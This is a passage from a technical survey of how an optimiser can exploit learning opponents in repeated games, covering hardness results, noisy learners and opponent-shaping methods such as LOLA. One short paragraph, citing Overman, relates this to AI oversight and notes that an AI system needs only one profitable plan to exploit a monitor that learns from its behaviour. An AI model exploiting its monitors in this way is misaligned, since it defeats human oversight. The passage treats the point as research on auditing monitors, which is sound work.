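Each move leads from one memory to another. The repeating sequence 1, 1, 2, which wins 2 in every round, is a cycle through the first three memories. In general, the best long-run plan is the cycle with the highest average payoff, and Richard Karp's 1978 algorithm finds it quickly. Repeating the cycle loses only a fixed amount compared with the exact optimum, however long the game lasts. But the number of memories grows exponentially with their length, reaching about 3.5 billion for three actions and a memory of 20 rounds.

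For longer memories, Ahmadi and colleagues give a faster method that earns at least half the best total when all the optimiser's payoffs are non-negative. The method divides the game into blocks as long as the learner's memory. The best plan earns at least half its total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks, so the method uses every other block to prepare the learner's memory and collects its payoff in the blocks between.

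In a zero-sum game, earning half the best possible total may be no better than playing cautiously. For example, if we add 1 to every payoff in matching pennies to make them non-negative, the optimiser can earn at most 2 a round. Half of that is 1, which is the value of the new game and so what cautious play already guarantees.

### A zero-sum game that encodes a logic puzzle

Without such limits on size, planning against follow-the-leader is NP-hard even in zero-sum games. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding a plan is still NP-hard when its total payoff only has to be within a constant factor of the best, or within $T^{\alpha}$ of the best for any fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

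The proof shows that an efficient planner could also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard puzzle. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". The solver has to set the variables so that every clause holds.

Ahmadi and colleagues turn a puzzle with $n$ variables into a game of $n+1$ rounds. The optimiser has two actions for each variable, one that sets it to true and one that sets it to false, and an action called Done. The learner has one action for each variable, one for each clause, and its own Done. If both players choose Done in the same round, the optimiser wins a very large payoff $L$. All its other payoffs are small.

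The learner plays Done only when that action has the highest past total, and the payoffs make this happen only after the optimiser has solved the puzzle. The table shows an example with three variables and the single clause above, in which the optimiser sets $x_1$ and $x_2$ to true and $x_3$ to false. Each entry is the change in one of the learner's totals relative to its total for Done.

| Optimiser's move | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Clause | Done |
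|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ true | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| $x_2$ true | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| $x_3$ false | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Done has the highest total after three rounds, so the learner plays it in the fourth and the optimiser gets $L$. If the optimiser had set $x_1$ to false, the clause would have failed with a total of +3, and the learner would have played the clause action. If the optimiser had set one variable twice, that variable's total would be at least +1. If the optimiser plays Done too early, the learner isn't playing it yet, because some variable's total is still at least as high as Done's and the learner breaks ties against Done.

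Setting one of the $n$ variables adds $n-2$ to its own total and subtracts 1 from every other variable's total. It also subtracts $n$ from the total of each clause that the move satisfies and adds 1 to the total of every other clause. After $n$ moves, every total is below zero exactly when the optimiser has set each variable once and satisfied every clause. Because $L$ is so large, any plan within a constant factor of the best must collect $L$ whenever the puzzle has a solution. Ahmadi and colleagues put many copies of this game side by side to show that a plan within $T^{\alpha}$ of the best is also hard to find.

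Greedy play can miss the large payoff. In the three-variable game with $L = 1{,}000$, a greedy optimiser that breaks ties in favour of lower-numbered variables alternates between setting $x_2$ and $x_1$. It never sets $x_3$ and earns 8 in total, while the plan in the table earns 1,004.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for greedy play, which only ensures a payoff within the learner's regret of the best plan's payoff. Follow-the-leader isn't a no-regret rule, so its regret can be as large as the full amount the optimiser hopes to win. In the plan from the table, the learner's regret is exactly 1,000. The payoff $L$ is also much larger than the number of rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the problem stays hard in zero-sum games with integer payoffs that are small compared with $T$.

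The hardness applies to the best plan, and an optimiser who settles for less can still exploit follow-the-leader easily by predicting every move.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Outside zero-sum games, the natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, again written $V$, which is what a player earns per round by announcing the best fixed mixed strategy and letting the other respond. Deng and colleagues show that against any no-regret learner the optimiser can earn at least $(V-\epsilon)T$, minus an amount that grows more slowly than $T$, for every $\epsilon > 0$. The optimiser plays the Stackelberg strategy mixed with a little of another strategy that makes the intended reply strictly best for the learner. Any other reply then earns the learner less by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose other replies in only a vanishing share of rounds. The result assumes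 that none of the learner's actions is *weakly dominated*, meaning that some mix of its other actions always does at least as well.

Whether the optimiser can earn more than this depends on the learner. A learning rule is *$\gamma$-mean-based* if it plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's. It is *mean-based* if $\gamma$ can shrink to zero as $T$ grows. Multiplicative weights is mean-based. With $\eta = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, its $\gamma$ is about 0.034, so an action 340 points behind gets less than 3.4% of the probability. Follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the totals before choosing the leader, is also mean-based.

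Deng and colleagues use a single game to exploit all mean-based learners. The version below fixes one payoff at 0.1, whereas in their game that payoff shrinks as $T$ grows. The optimiser's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimiser announces a strategy that plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid, and the optimiser loses 2. If the optimiser announces Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

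Against a mean-based learner, the optimiser plays Top for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest. At the halfway point the learner's totals are 500 for Left, −5,000 for Mid and 0 for Right. After another 500 rounds Left falls to 0 and Right takes the lead. Mid gains 1 a round throughout the second half, but only catches up at the very end. The optimiser earns about 9,000 against a learner that follows the leader, which plays Right for about 4,500 rounds, and about 8,830 against multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.1$.

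The learner has no regret in this game. It earns 500 in the first half, loses it while Left falls, and then earns nothing, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0. But every time it played Right in the second half, it could have earned 1 more by playing Mid.

*Swap regret* measures this mistake. It is the most a learner could have gained by replacing each action with another, using the same replacement every time it played that action. Here, replacing Right with Mid would have gained about 4,500. Under a *no-swap-regret rule*, swap regret grows more slowly than $T$. In 2005, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule.

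Deng and colleagues prove that over $T$ rounds against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimiser can't earn more than $VT$ plus an amount that grows more slowly than $T$, where $V$ is the Stackelberg value. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner plays $j$, that action must be close to a best response to the optimiser's average play, because otherwise the learner could gain a lot by swapping it for another. By the definition of $V$, the optimiser then earns no more than about $V$ a round in that group.

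When the learner has only two actions, every no-regret rule is also a no-swap-regret rule. The only possible replacements are to always use the first action, always use the second, or exchange the two. A no-regret rule keeps the gains from the first two replacements small, and the gain from exchanging is their sum, so it is small too. With three or more actions, no rule can be both mean-based and no-swap-regret, because the optimiser would then earn both about 9,000 and almost nothing in the game above.

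Planning against a no-swap-regret learner is easy. The optimiser can find the Stackelberg strategy by solving one linear program for each of the learner's actions, and no other plan does much better.

Planning against a mean-based learner is harder, because the optimiser has to choose a path for the learner's totals. Deng and colleagues divide the possible totals into regions, one for each action that could have the highest total. The path starts at the origin, and the optimiser's payoff at each moment depends on which region the path is in. They prove that, when the optimiser fixes its plan in advance, the best average payoff along such a path is what it can guarantee per round in a long game against every mean-based learner.

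The learner's action doesn't change within a region, so the optimiser can replace several moves there with their average. In the example, this leaves one step while Left leads and one while Right leads. Deng and colleagues conjecture that an optimal path never needs more steps than the learner has actions, although the optimiser may have to repeat the steps in a growing cycle.

Even a path with few steps can take many rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues build a game in which follow-the-leader plays the action the optimiser wants only after several of its totals return to zero at the same time. The optimiser's moves change those totals by different prime numbers. With the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the optimiser needs 12,901 rounds to collect its only payoff.

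Greedy play has no guarantee outside zero-sum games. In another of Ahmadi and colleagues' examples, a greedy optimiser always plays the same action and earns 1 a round against follow-the-leader. If it gave up that payoff in every other round, it would earn $B$ in the rounds between, where $B$ can be set arbitrarily large.

### From follow-the-leader to every mean-based learner

Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best path. In 2024, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis gave the first evidence that no efficient method exists in general, showing that planning against follow-the-leader is NP-hard in games that aren't zero-sum. Their result applies only to finding plans that come within a constant amount of the best total, and a plan could miss by more than that and still lose almost nothing per round in a long game. The result also depends on the learner being able to switch completely from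 one round to the next and having about as many actions as there are rounds.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) showed in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for playing against multiplicative weights can always come within $cT$ of the best total payoff over $T$ rounds, for some constant $c > 0$. This holds even if the step size is as small as $1/T^{0.99}$, so the learner changes very slowly, and even if the number of actions is a tiny power of $T$.

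The proof uses a version of the travelling-salesman problem in which each road has weight 1 or 2 and the goal is to find the tour with the highest total weight that visits every city once and returns to its starting point. The optimiser has an action for each road in each direction. If it plays a road for many rounds, the learner comes to favour that road, and the optimiser then collects that road's weight whenever it plays a road that starts where the first one ends. The learner also has alarm actions for each city, which earn the optimiser nothing. If the optimiser uses too many roads into or out of one city, the learner switches to an alarm action and the optimiser earns nothing from then on. The most profitable plans therefore follow a tour.

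This construction shows only that plans very close to optimal are hard to compute. The strongest known hardness result for these tours is that guaranteeing more than about 99.9% of the best weight is NP-hard, so an efficient method might still earn 99% of the best payoff in these games.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis later extended the result to every mean-based rule whose $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough as $T$ grows. These rules include follow-the-regularised-leader with the entropy, Euclidean and Tsallis penalties, if the step size isn't too small. The problem stays hard even if the optimiser may use mixed strategies and only has to match the best plan made of pure actions.

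The reduction starts from another NP-hard problem, finding a large *independent set* in a graph, which is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The optimiser has two actions for each vertex, one to activate it and one to harvest it, plus a setup action that lowers the learner's totals. The learner has a rewarding action for each vertex and alarm actions for the vertices and edges. The optimiser earns 1 only when it harvests a vertex while the learner plays that vertex's rewarding action.

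In a graph with three vertices in a row, A–B–C, the optimiser first plays 300 rounds of setup, which bring the total for each rewarding action to −100 and for each alarm to −150. It then activates A for 150 rounds. This raises the total for A's rewarding action to 50, while the totals for A's alarm and the alarm for the edge A–B reach 0. The learner then plays A's rewarding action, and the optimiser collects reward for about 50 rounds, until that action's total is back to 0. The optimiser can do the same with C, which has no edge to A.

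If the optimiser instead activates B after A, the alarm for the edge A–B records both activations and rises to 150, above the 50 for B's rewarding action, so the learner plays the alarm and the optimiser earns nothing from harvesting B. Each vertex of an independent set is therefore worth about 50 points, and a neighbour of a harvested vertex is worth nothing. The optimiser could lower the alarms again with more setup, but that takes time, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that the extra setup doesn't help enough to matter.

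Allowing mixed strategies doesn't make the problem easier either, because the learner's totals depend only on how much the optimiser has played each action. From these amounts in any profitable plan, one can directly read a large independent set, even if the amounts aren't whole numbers.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis' bounds also rule out efficient methods for finding much less accurate plans than those covered by the travelling-salesman construction. An efficient method that always earned 30% of the best total would be enough to solve the independent set problem they start from.

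These are all worst-case results. The graphs and games are artificial, and the number of actions has to grow with the number of rounds, because with a fixed number of actions dynamic programming would solve the problem efficiently against a count-based learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis ask whether small random changes to the payoffs would make planning easy.

### One step away from zero-sum

Let $A$ and $B$ be the payoff matrices of the optimiser and the learner. A zero-sum game has $A + B = 0$. The simplest departure from this is a *rank-one game*, in which each entry of $A+B$ is a product $u_i v_j$, where $u_i$ depends only on the optimiser's action and $v_j$ only on the learner's. The game in which the optimiser trains the learner and then harvests is rank-one, because the two payoffs add up to 1 when the learner plays its second action and to 0 otherwise, whatever the optimiser does.

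Rank-one games are easy in one important respect, because a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium. Overman shows in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* that planning against a learner is still hard. Against multiplicative weights in continuous time, the optimiser's total payoff is

$$\Phi(S(0)) - \Phi(S(T)) + \int_0^T \big(u^\top x(t)\big)\big(v^\top y(t)\big)\,dt .$$

The first part is the fall in the potential, as in a zero-sum game, where a convex program finds the best constant strategy. The integral does not appear in the zero-sum case, and its value can depend on the order of the optimiser's moves.

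Overman proves that estimating the best total payoff to within 1/10 is NP-hard. The proof starts from the problem of finding a graph's largest *clique*, a group of vertices that all have edges to one another. Suppose we spread a total weight of 1 over the vertices and add up $2z_pz_q$ for every edge, where $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the weights at its ends. In 1965, Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved that the largest possible sum is $1 - 1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique. For a triangle, the largest sum is 2/3, which we get by putting a weight of 1/3 on each vertex.

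In Overman's game the optimiser has an action for each vertex, and the learner has four actions for each edge. The learner's reaction to past play makes the integral close to a multiple of the Motzkin–Straus sum, while the fall in the potential is negligible. With $n$ vertices, the best total is almost exactly

$$\frac{n^2}{3}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\omega}\Big).$$

In a graph with ten vertices, this value is 25 if the largest clique has four vertices and about 22.2 if it has three. An estimate that is off by at most 1/10 is therefore enough to determine the size of the largest clique.

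In these games, a constant strategy can earn very close to the optimum, so the difficulty lies in choosing the mix, not in timing. Overman's result is weaker in one way than the hardness results for other games. When he rescales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, the game becomes very long but the gap stays at 1/10, so an efficient method might still come close to the best payoff per round.

In some rank-one games, the best exploiting play is easy to compute. If the learner has two actions and all the $u_i$ have the same sign, the optimiser never needs to return to an action after leaving it. It can sort its actions by a simple ratio and then only has to decide how long to play each one. When the optimiser also has two actions, it needs at most one switch, whatever the signs.

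Overman relates the hardness to AI oversight, where a monitor may learn from an AI system's past behaviour when to intervene. A system needs only one profitable plan to exploit the monitor, but an auditor certifying that the monitor is safe has to bound the payoff of every plan. Estimating the highest of those payoffs is NP-hard in the worst case.

Overman leaves open whether an efficient method exists for rank-one games in which the learner has exactly three actions, and how hard the problem is when the players move in rounds.

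## When the opponent's algorithm is unknown or noisy

Some plans against a learner work with only a rough idea of its rule. In matching pennies, alternating heads and tails earns a surplus against multiplicative weights whatever the step size. Other plans depend on details such as the step size. In the game where the optimiser can pass or gamble, the best plan against multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.1$ is to gamble three times, which earns about 5.9 in total. If $\eta$ is actually 0.3, three gambles earn about 2.5, less than the 4 that one gamble would have earned. If it is 0.01, three gambles earn about 11, while 22 would have earned about 39.

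### Finding the rule within a family

Ahmadi and colleagues consider an optimiser who knows only that the learner uses one of a finite family $F$ of count-based rules, each of which depends on the optimiser's last $m$ moves.

If the rules are deterministic, the optimiser can find the opponent's rule by elimination. It looks for a sequence of $m$ moves after which two of the remaining rules would reply differently, plays those moves and observes the reply. Each test removes at least one rule, so the search takes at most about $m|F|$ rounds. The optimiser then computes the best plan against the remaining rule.

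Suppose the game is matching pennies, the memory is two moves, and the family has three rules:

| Optimiser's last two moves | Follow-the-leader | Copy the majority | Always heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | tails | heads | heads |
| One of each | heads | heads | heads |
| Tails, tails | heads | tails | heads |

The optimiser shows heads twice. If the learner replies with tails in round 3, it is following the leader. Otherwise the optimiser shows tails twice, and the learner's reply in round 5 shows which of the other two rules it is using.

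In matching pennies, the optimiser could skip these tests and predict by majority vote, losing at most one round with three candidates. Tests matter in games where the learner mistakes that benefit the optimiser most come after moves the optimiser would otherwise have no reason to play.

A single reply can't eliminate a rule that randomises. If one rule shows heads 50% of the time after a certain history and another shows it 60% of the time, the optimiser needs about 270 replies to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error. If the opponent remembers ten moves, recreating that history takes ten rounds each time, so the test takes about 2,700 rounds.

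Ahmadi and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a *multi-armed bandit* instead of trying to identify the rule. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and has to balance trying them out against using the best one so far. A single move's payoff depends on the learner's memory, so each option is a sequence of $2m$ moves. The first half overwrites that memory, so the second half has the same average payoff every time.

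For each rule in the family, the optimiser computes the sequence of $2m$ moves whose second half would get the highest payoff against that rule. A standard bandit algorithm then chooses among these $|F|$ sequences and gradually concentrates on the one with the highest payoff. That sequence may have been designed for the wrong rule, but the optimiser settles on it only if its payoff is about as high as that of the sequence designed for the right one.

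When the optimiser's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this method earns at least half of the best possible total, minus an amount of order $\sqrt{|F|mT} + m$. With ten rules, a memory of five and 10,000 rounds, the square root is about 700. As in their method for long memories, the factor of one half appears because the optimiser counts on earning only in the second half of each sequence.

The guarantee also requires a "blank" action that gives both players zero. Playing it $m$ times clears the learner's memory and returns it to its opening behaviour. The optimiser can therefore repeat any profitable sequence, so the best total grows in proportion to $T$ and eventually far exceeds the square-root term. The blank action also handles the opening rounds, when the learner has seen fewer than $m$ moves, because a short history has the same effect as a full one padded with blanks. Many games, including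 matching pennies, have no such action.

The bandit algorithm uses only payoffs, although each of the learner's moves also provides evidence about every rule in the family. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that a method using this evidence might do better.

### A learner that acts on noisy totals

A learner may follow a known rule but apply it to inaccurate information. A goalkeeper may rely on unreliable reports about where a kicker likes to shoot, and an advertising platform has to estimate how often people click. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis model this by adding a random error $Z_t$ to the learner's totals $S_t$. The learner plays the mixed strategy $y$ that maximises

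$$\eta_t\,(S_t + Z_t)^\top y - h(y),$$

where $h$ is the penalty of its follow-the-regularised-leader rule. The step size $\eta_t$ never rises, but $t\eta_t$ grows without limit. The errors may depend on one another across actions and rounds, as long as the differences between them grow more slowly than $t$. The optimiser knows the game, the rule and the step sizes. It never sees the errors, and it fixes its plan in advance.

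If the optimiser repeats a max-min strategy, the learner still abandons actions that are not best responses, because their totals fall further behind by a fixed amount each round and the gap eventually exceeds any error. The best responses have equal totals, so the errors and the penalty determine how the learner mixes them.

The result depends on whether the errors are fresh in each round or accumulate. Suppose independent errors of typical size 1 accumulate for 10,000 rounds, to a typical size of 100. The learner multiplies this by its step size:

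- With a step size of $t^{-3/4}$, the product is 0.1, and the learner mixes its best responses almost evenly.
- With $t^{-1/2}$, it is 1, and the learner's mix varies noticeably from one run to the next.
- With $t^{-1/4}$, it is 10, and the learner nearly always plays whichever best response the errors favour.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis found the same three patterns when they simulated 5,000 games of rock-paper-scissors, each a million rounds long.

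**Fixed play.** Without noise, an optimiser that repeats one strategy can earn only a bounded surplus against multiplicative weights with a shrinking step size. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that this remains true with noise under two conditions. The probability that the learner gives its bad actions must have a finite sum over all rounds, and so must the chance of an error large enough to hide how bad those actions are. Both conditions hold for the entropy and Euclidean penalties when the step size is proportional to $t^{-\rho}$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and the errors have mean zero and finite variance. The errors may be fresh each round or accumulate from independent draws. A Tsallis penalty with parameter $q$ also needs $\rho < q$. The optimiser's strategy must not depend on the length of the game.

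**Play aimed at the learner's average response.** Let $\mu$ be the learner's average mix, over all possible errors, once it has settled down against the max-min strategy $x^*$. Every action in $\mu$ is a best response to $x^*$, but another strategy $x^\dagger$ may earn more than the value against $\mu$. Call the difference $g$. The optimiser can't simply switch to $x^\dagger$, because the learner would adapt. Instead it plays $x^\dagger$ with a small probability

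$$\varepsilon_t = c\Big(\frac{1}{\eta_{t+1}} - \frac{1}{\eta_t}\Big)$$

and $x^*$ otherwise, for a small constant $c$. By round $t$ these probabilities add up to $c(1/\eta_t - 1/\eta_0)$. The learner multiplies its totals by $\eta_t$, so all the deviations so far have an effect of at most about $c$ on its mix. The optimiser's surplus is at least

$$\frac{c\,g}{2\eta_T} - C,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $T$.

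The nine gambles spread over 10,000 rounds, described earlier for the step size $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, follow this schedule with $c = 0.09$. The learner's probability of picking its first action settles near 0.29, so each gamble earns about 1.9.

The theorem requires the learner's average mix to converge, $g$ to be positive, and $1/\eta_t$ to rise by a bounded amount each round, as it does for $\eta_t = t^{-\rho}$. The optimiser must know $\mu$ well enough to find a strategy that exploits it, but does not need to know how long the game will last.

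Noise can make a learner exploitable when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors makes large accumulating errors about rock and very small ones about paper and scissors, and uses a step size of $t^{-1/4}$. Half the time it greatly overrates rock and plays it, and half the time it greatly underrates rock and plays paper or scissors. Its average mix is therefore one half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, and paper earns $1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4$ a round against this mix. Without the errors, the learner would settle on the even mix, against which $g$ is zero.

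**Alternating play.** When $g$ is zero, the optimiser can still alternate two strategies that average to $x^*$. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that this earns at least an amount of the order of the sum of the step sizes, under three conditions:

- The game must meet the same condition as without noise, that two of the learner's best responses differ against some action that $x^*$ uses.
- The learner must stay responsive. The errors must leave a positive chance that it gives real weight to both of those responses.
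- Changes in the step size and the errors between neighbouring rounds must move the learner much less than the optimiser's own moves do.

Accumulating errors can break the second condition. In matching pennies with a step size of $t^{-1/4}$, the errors push the learner's two totals about $\sqrt t$ apart by round $t$. One move by the optimiser changes that gap by only 2, so it changes the learner's choice in only about one round in $\sqrt t$. The optimiser's gains therefore add up to order $\sqrt T$ instead of $T^{3/4}$, which over 10,000 rounds is roughly 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. No plan fixed in advance can earn more than order $\sqrt T$ against this learner.

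| Errors | Step size | Learner's mix of best responses | Aimed play, if $g > 0$ | Alternating play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or fresh each round | $t^{-\rho}$, $0<\rho<1$ | Even | $T^{\rho}$ | $T^{1-\rho}$ |
| Accumulating | $\rho > 1/2$ | Even | $T^{\rho}$ | $T^{1-\rho}$ |
| Accumulating | $\rho = 1/2$ | Random | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Accumulating | $\rho < 1/2$ | Nearly a single action | $T^{\rho}$ | $\sqrt T$ in matching pennies |

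The last two columns give the order of the guaranteed surplus. For accumulating errors, the figures for alternating play with $\rho \ge 1/2$ require a further condition on how the errors' distribution changes from round to round. Normally distributed errors satisfy this condition.

These kinds of noise therefore don't protect the learner by themselves. At the usual step size of $1/\sqrt t$, both active plans earn order $\sqrt T$, as they do without noise. But the theorems assume that the optimiser's moves don't affect the errors. A learner that sees only the payoff of the action it played violates this assumption, because its errors depend on both players' actions.

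### Estimating a learner's policy and speed

An optimiser can also try to work out what the learner is doing from its moves. Chang and Kaelbling did this in *Playing is believing* (2001) against a *policy hill-climber*, which estimates the payoff of each action from experience and, in every round, shifts a small fixed amount of probability towards the action with the highest estimate.

Their program looks at the learner's last 5,000 moves to estimate its current mix. It compares this with the mix 5,000 rounds earlier to estimate how fast the learner changes. While the program is winning, it plays its best action for certain. While it is losing, it changes its own mix at the learner's speed. In matching pennies this produces a cycle:

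| Phase | Learner's probability of heads | Optimiser | Optimiser's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls from 1 to 1/2 | Always heads | 1/2 |
| 2 | Falls from 1/2 to 0 | Moves from always heads to an even mix | −1/6 |
| 3 | Rises from 0 to 1/2 | Always tails | 1/2 |
| 4 | Rises from 1/2 to 1 | Moves from always tails to an even mix | −1/6 |

All four phases last equally long, so the optimiser averages 1/6 of a penny a round. In phase 2 it accepts losses to draw the learner all the way to tails, then switches at once, while the learner can only move back gradually. The learner's average loss per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

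The figure of 1/6 assumes that the optimiser knows the learner's mix and speed exactly. Using estimates instead, the program earned about 0.08 a round over 100,000 rounds against a variant of the hill-climber that changes its speed depending on whether it is winning. Part of the shortfall must come from delay, since an average over 5,000 rounds describes the learner as it was about 2,500 rounds earlier.

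The cycle isn't the best possible play either. In this idealised version the learner moves at the same speed however small its advantage, so an optimiser could show heads only slightly more than half the time in phase 2, lose almost nothing there, and earn close to 1/4 a round overall. A real hill-climber estimates its advantage from noisy results, so the optimiser would need a larger margin.

Chang and Kaelbling's program also played a multiplicative weights learner. They report only that it earned at least the equilibrium payoff in the long run, which a max-min strategy also guarantees.

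### Differentiating through the learner's next step

The hill-climber program waits for the learner to drift. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, build the learner's reaction into every update of the optimiser's own strategy. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the learner takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ after each game. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' settings and $u(x,y)$ the optimiser's payoff in a zero-sum game. The learner's expected step is $\Delta y = -\eta\nabla_y u$. LOLA climbs the payoff after that step, $u(x, y+\Delta y)$, and to first order its direction is

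$$\nabla_x u \;-\; \eta\,(\nabla^2_{xy}u)\,\nabla_y u .$$

The second term is the reaction term from the discussion of min-max problems, for a maximiser that takes a single step from its current position. Foerster and colleagues note the similarity to unrolled GANs. Their method can also estimate the term from sampled play when the players can't compute exact derivatives.

A single round of matching pennies shows what the term does. Let $a = 2p-1$ and $b = 2q-1$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two players' probabilities of heads, so that $u = ab$. If both players follow their ordinary gradients, they spiral away from the even mix, as in the Dirac-GAN. LOLA adds $-\eta a$ to the optimiser's direction, pulling it back towards the even mix. If both players use LOLA with step size $\eta$, each step multiplies $a^2+b^2$ by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, so they spiral inwards. Foerster and colleagues found that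 two LOLA players also converged to the equilibrium in repeated matching pennies, where each player's choice could depend on the previous round. At that equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is zero.

Against an ordinary gradient learner with the same step size, a LOLA player does earn a little. The update rules become

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta(b - \eta a), \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta a ,$$

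and the two players circle the even mix without spiralling in or out. Since $b^2$ doesn't grow in the long run, its average change must be zero. That change is $-2\eta ab + \eta^2a^2$, so the optimiser's average payoff is $\eta/2$ times the average of $a^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $a$ swinging between −0.5 and 0.5, this is about 0.006 a round. As in the alternating plans, the optimiser profits from the learner's delay, but here the players also have to start away from the even mix.

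LOLA's model of the opponent is often wrong. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA treats the other player as an ordinary gradient learner with a guessed step size. If both players use LOLA, each has the wrong model of the other. This is harmless in the matching pennies calculation, but in other games LOLA can push the players away from stable solutions.

In Foerster and colleagues' tournament of learning methods, LOLA's score in repeated matching pennies was within the margin of error of the best. A version of LOLA can estimate the opponent's strategy from its moves, without direct access to it, but still assumes that the opponent follows its own gradient.

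### A shaping rule found by training

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to find the update rule instead of deriving it. In its method, DUOS, the players play matches of 20 rounds. After each match, the network receives a record that includes the optimiser's own payoffs and how often the opponent chose each action. It then adjusts the optimiser's probability of playing heads following each possible outcome of the previous round. The network does not receive the opponent's strategy, learning rule or payoffs.

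Lee and colleagues trained the network to earn as much as possible over a series of 100 matches. Its opponents were copies of itself, gradient learners, and players that almost always made the same move. They then trained new opponents to beat the network, added them to the mixture, and continued training the network. They repeated this process six times.

In the tournament, each pair played 50 matches, for a total of 1,000 rounds. The table gives the payoff per round in matching pennies for four of the seven methods. M-FOS and SHAPER are earlier methods that train a neural network in advance to influence learners.

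| Method | What it observes about the opponent | Against a gradient learner | Against LOLA | Average over six opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Its strategy | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| SHAPER | Its moves | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| DUOS | Its moves | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| LOLA with an estimated opponent | Its moves | −0.02 | – | −0.08 |

M-FOS won the most against the gradient learner but lost 0.35 a round to SHAPER, which had the best average. DUOS had the second-best average and no losing record against any opponent. LOLA earned nothing from the gradient learner, even though it assumes that kind of opponent. This may be because the gain calculated above is small, and errors in estimates from a few noisy rounds could easily cancel it.

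The surplus of 0.19 a round totals 190 over the 1,000 rounds. A multiplicative weights learner with a well-chosen step size would lose at most about 37 to any opponent over the same number of rounds. The gradient learner in the tournament updates only once every 20 rounds and has no such guarantee, so these results show how well shaping works against a weak learner.

Training against specialised opponents cut the rule's exploitability, which measures how much such an opponent can win from it, from 0.376 to 0.144. It also raised the average tournament score from 0.03 to 0.07. Each rule still depends on its training. Lee and colleagues trained a separate rule for matching pennies, using a mixture of opponents that already included gradient learners.

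### Advice that may be wrong

An optimiser may also be given a prediction about the learner without knowing how good it is. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study two kinds: a simulator that predicts the learner's next mixed strategy from any history of play, and a guess at the learner's payoff matrix. The games need not be zero-sum, and the optimiser knows only its own payoffs.

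They measure the error in advice by its effect on the optimiser's payoff. The optimiser computes the Stackelberg strategy that would be optimal if the advice were true. The error is the difference between what this strategy earns against the real learner's best response and the true Stackelberg value. A predicted matrix can therefore be wrong in every entry and still have zero error.

Without advice such as a simulator of the learner, an optimiser can need a number of rounds exponential in the number of its actions to find a nearly optimal Stackelberg strategy against some mean-based learners. These learners respond to their whole past, so each new experiment has to outweigh the earlier ones. An optimiser with a simulator can avoid this by restarting it for every experiment. Handina and colleagues prove that if the simulator has low regret from early on and an error of at most $\delta$, the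 optimiser gets within $\delta+\epsilon$ of the Stackelberg value after a number of interactions polynomial in the numbers of actions and $1/\epsilon$, including interactions with the simulator.

If nobody vouches for the advice, the optimiser would like to earn nearly the Stackelberg value when the advice is good and still have no regret when it is bad. This is possible when both players have two actions and the learner has low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds. In one of Handina and colleagues' examples, the payoffs are as follows, with the optimiser's first in each cell:

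| | Learner: 1 | Learner: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser: 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Optimiser: 2 | 1, −5 | −10, −1 |

The learner prefers its first action as long as the optimiser plays action 1 at least two thirds of the time. In the Stackelberg strategy, the optimiser plays action 1 exactly that often and earns 1/3 a round. Suppose the advice puts the threshold at 0.7. The optimiser can test this by playing action 1 with probability 0.65 for a while and then 0.75. Here the learner's reply changes between the two, so the true threshold lies between them and the advice is close enough. If the reply hadn't changed, the optimiser would ignore the advice and use a no-regret rule.

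Such a test can lead to large losses. At 0.65 the learner plays its second action and the optimiser loses 3.5 a round. If this lasts 100 rounds, the optimiser needs 1,400 rounds at 0.75, where it gains 0.25 a round, to recover the loss.

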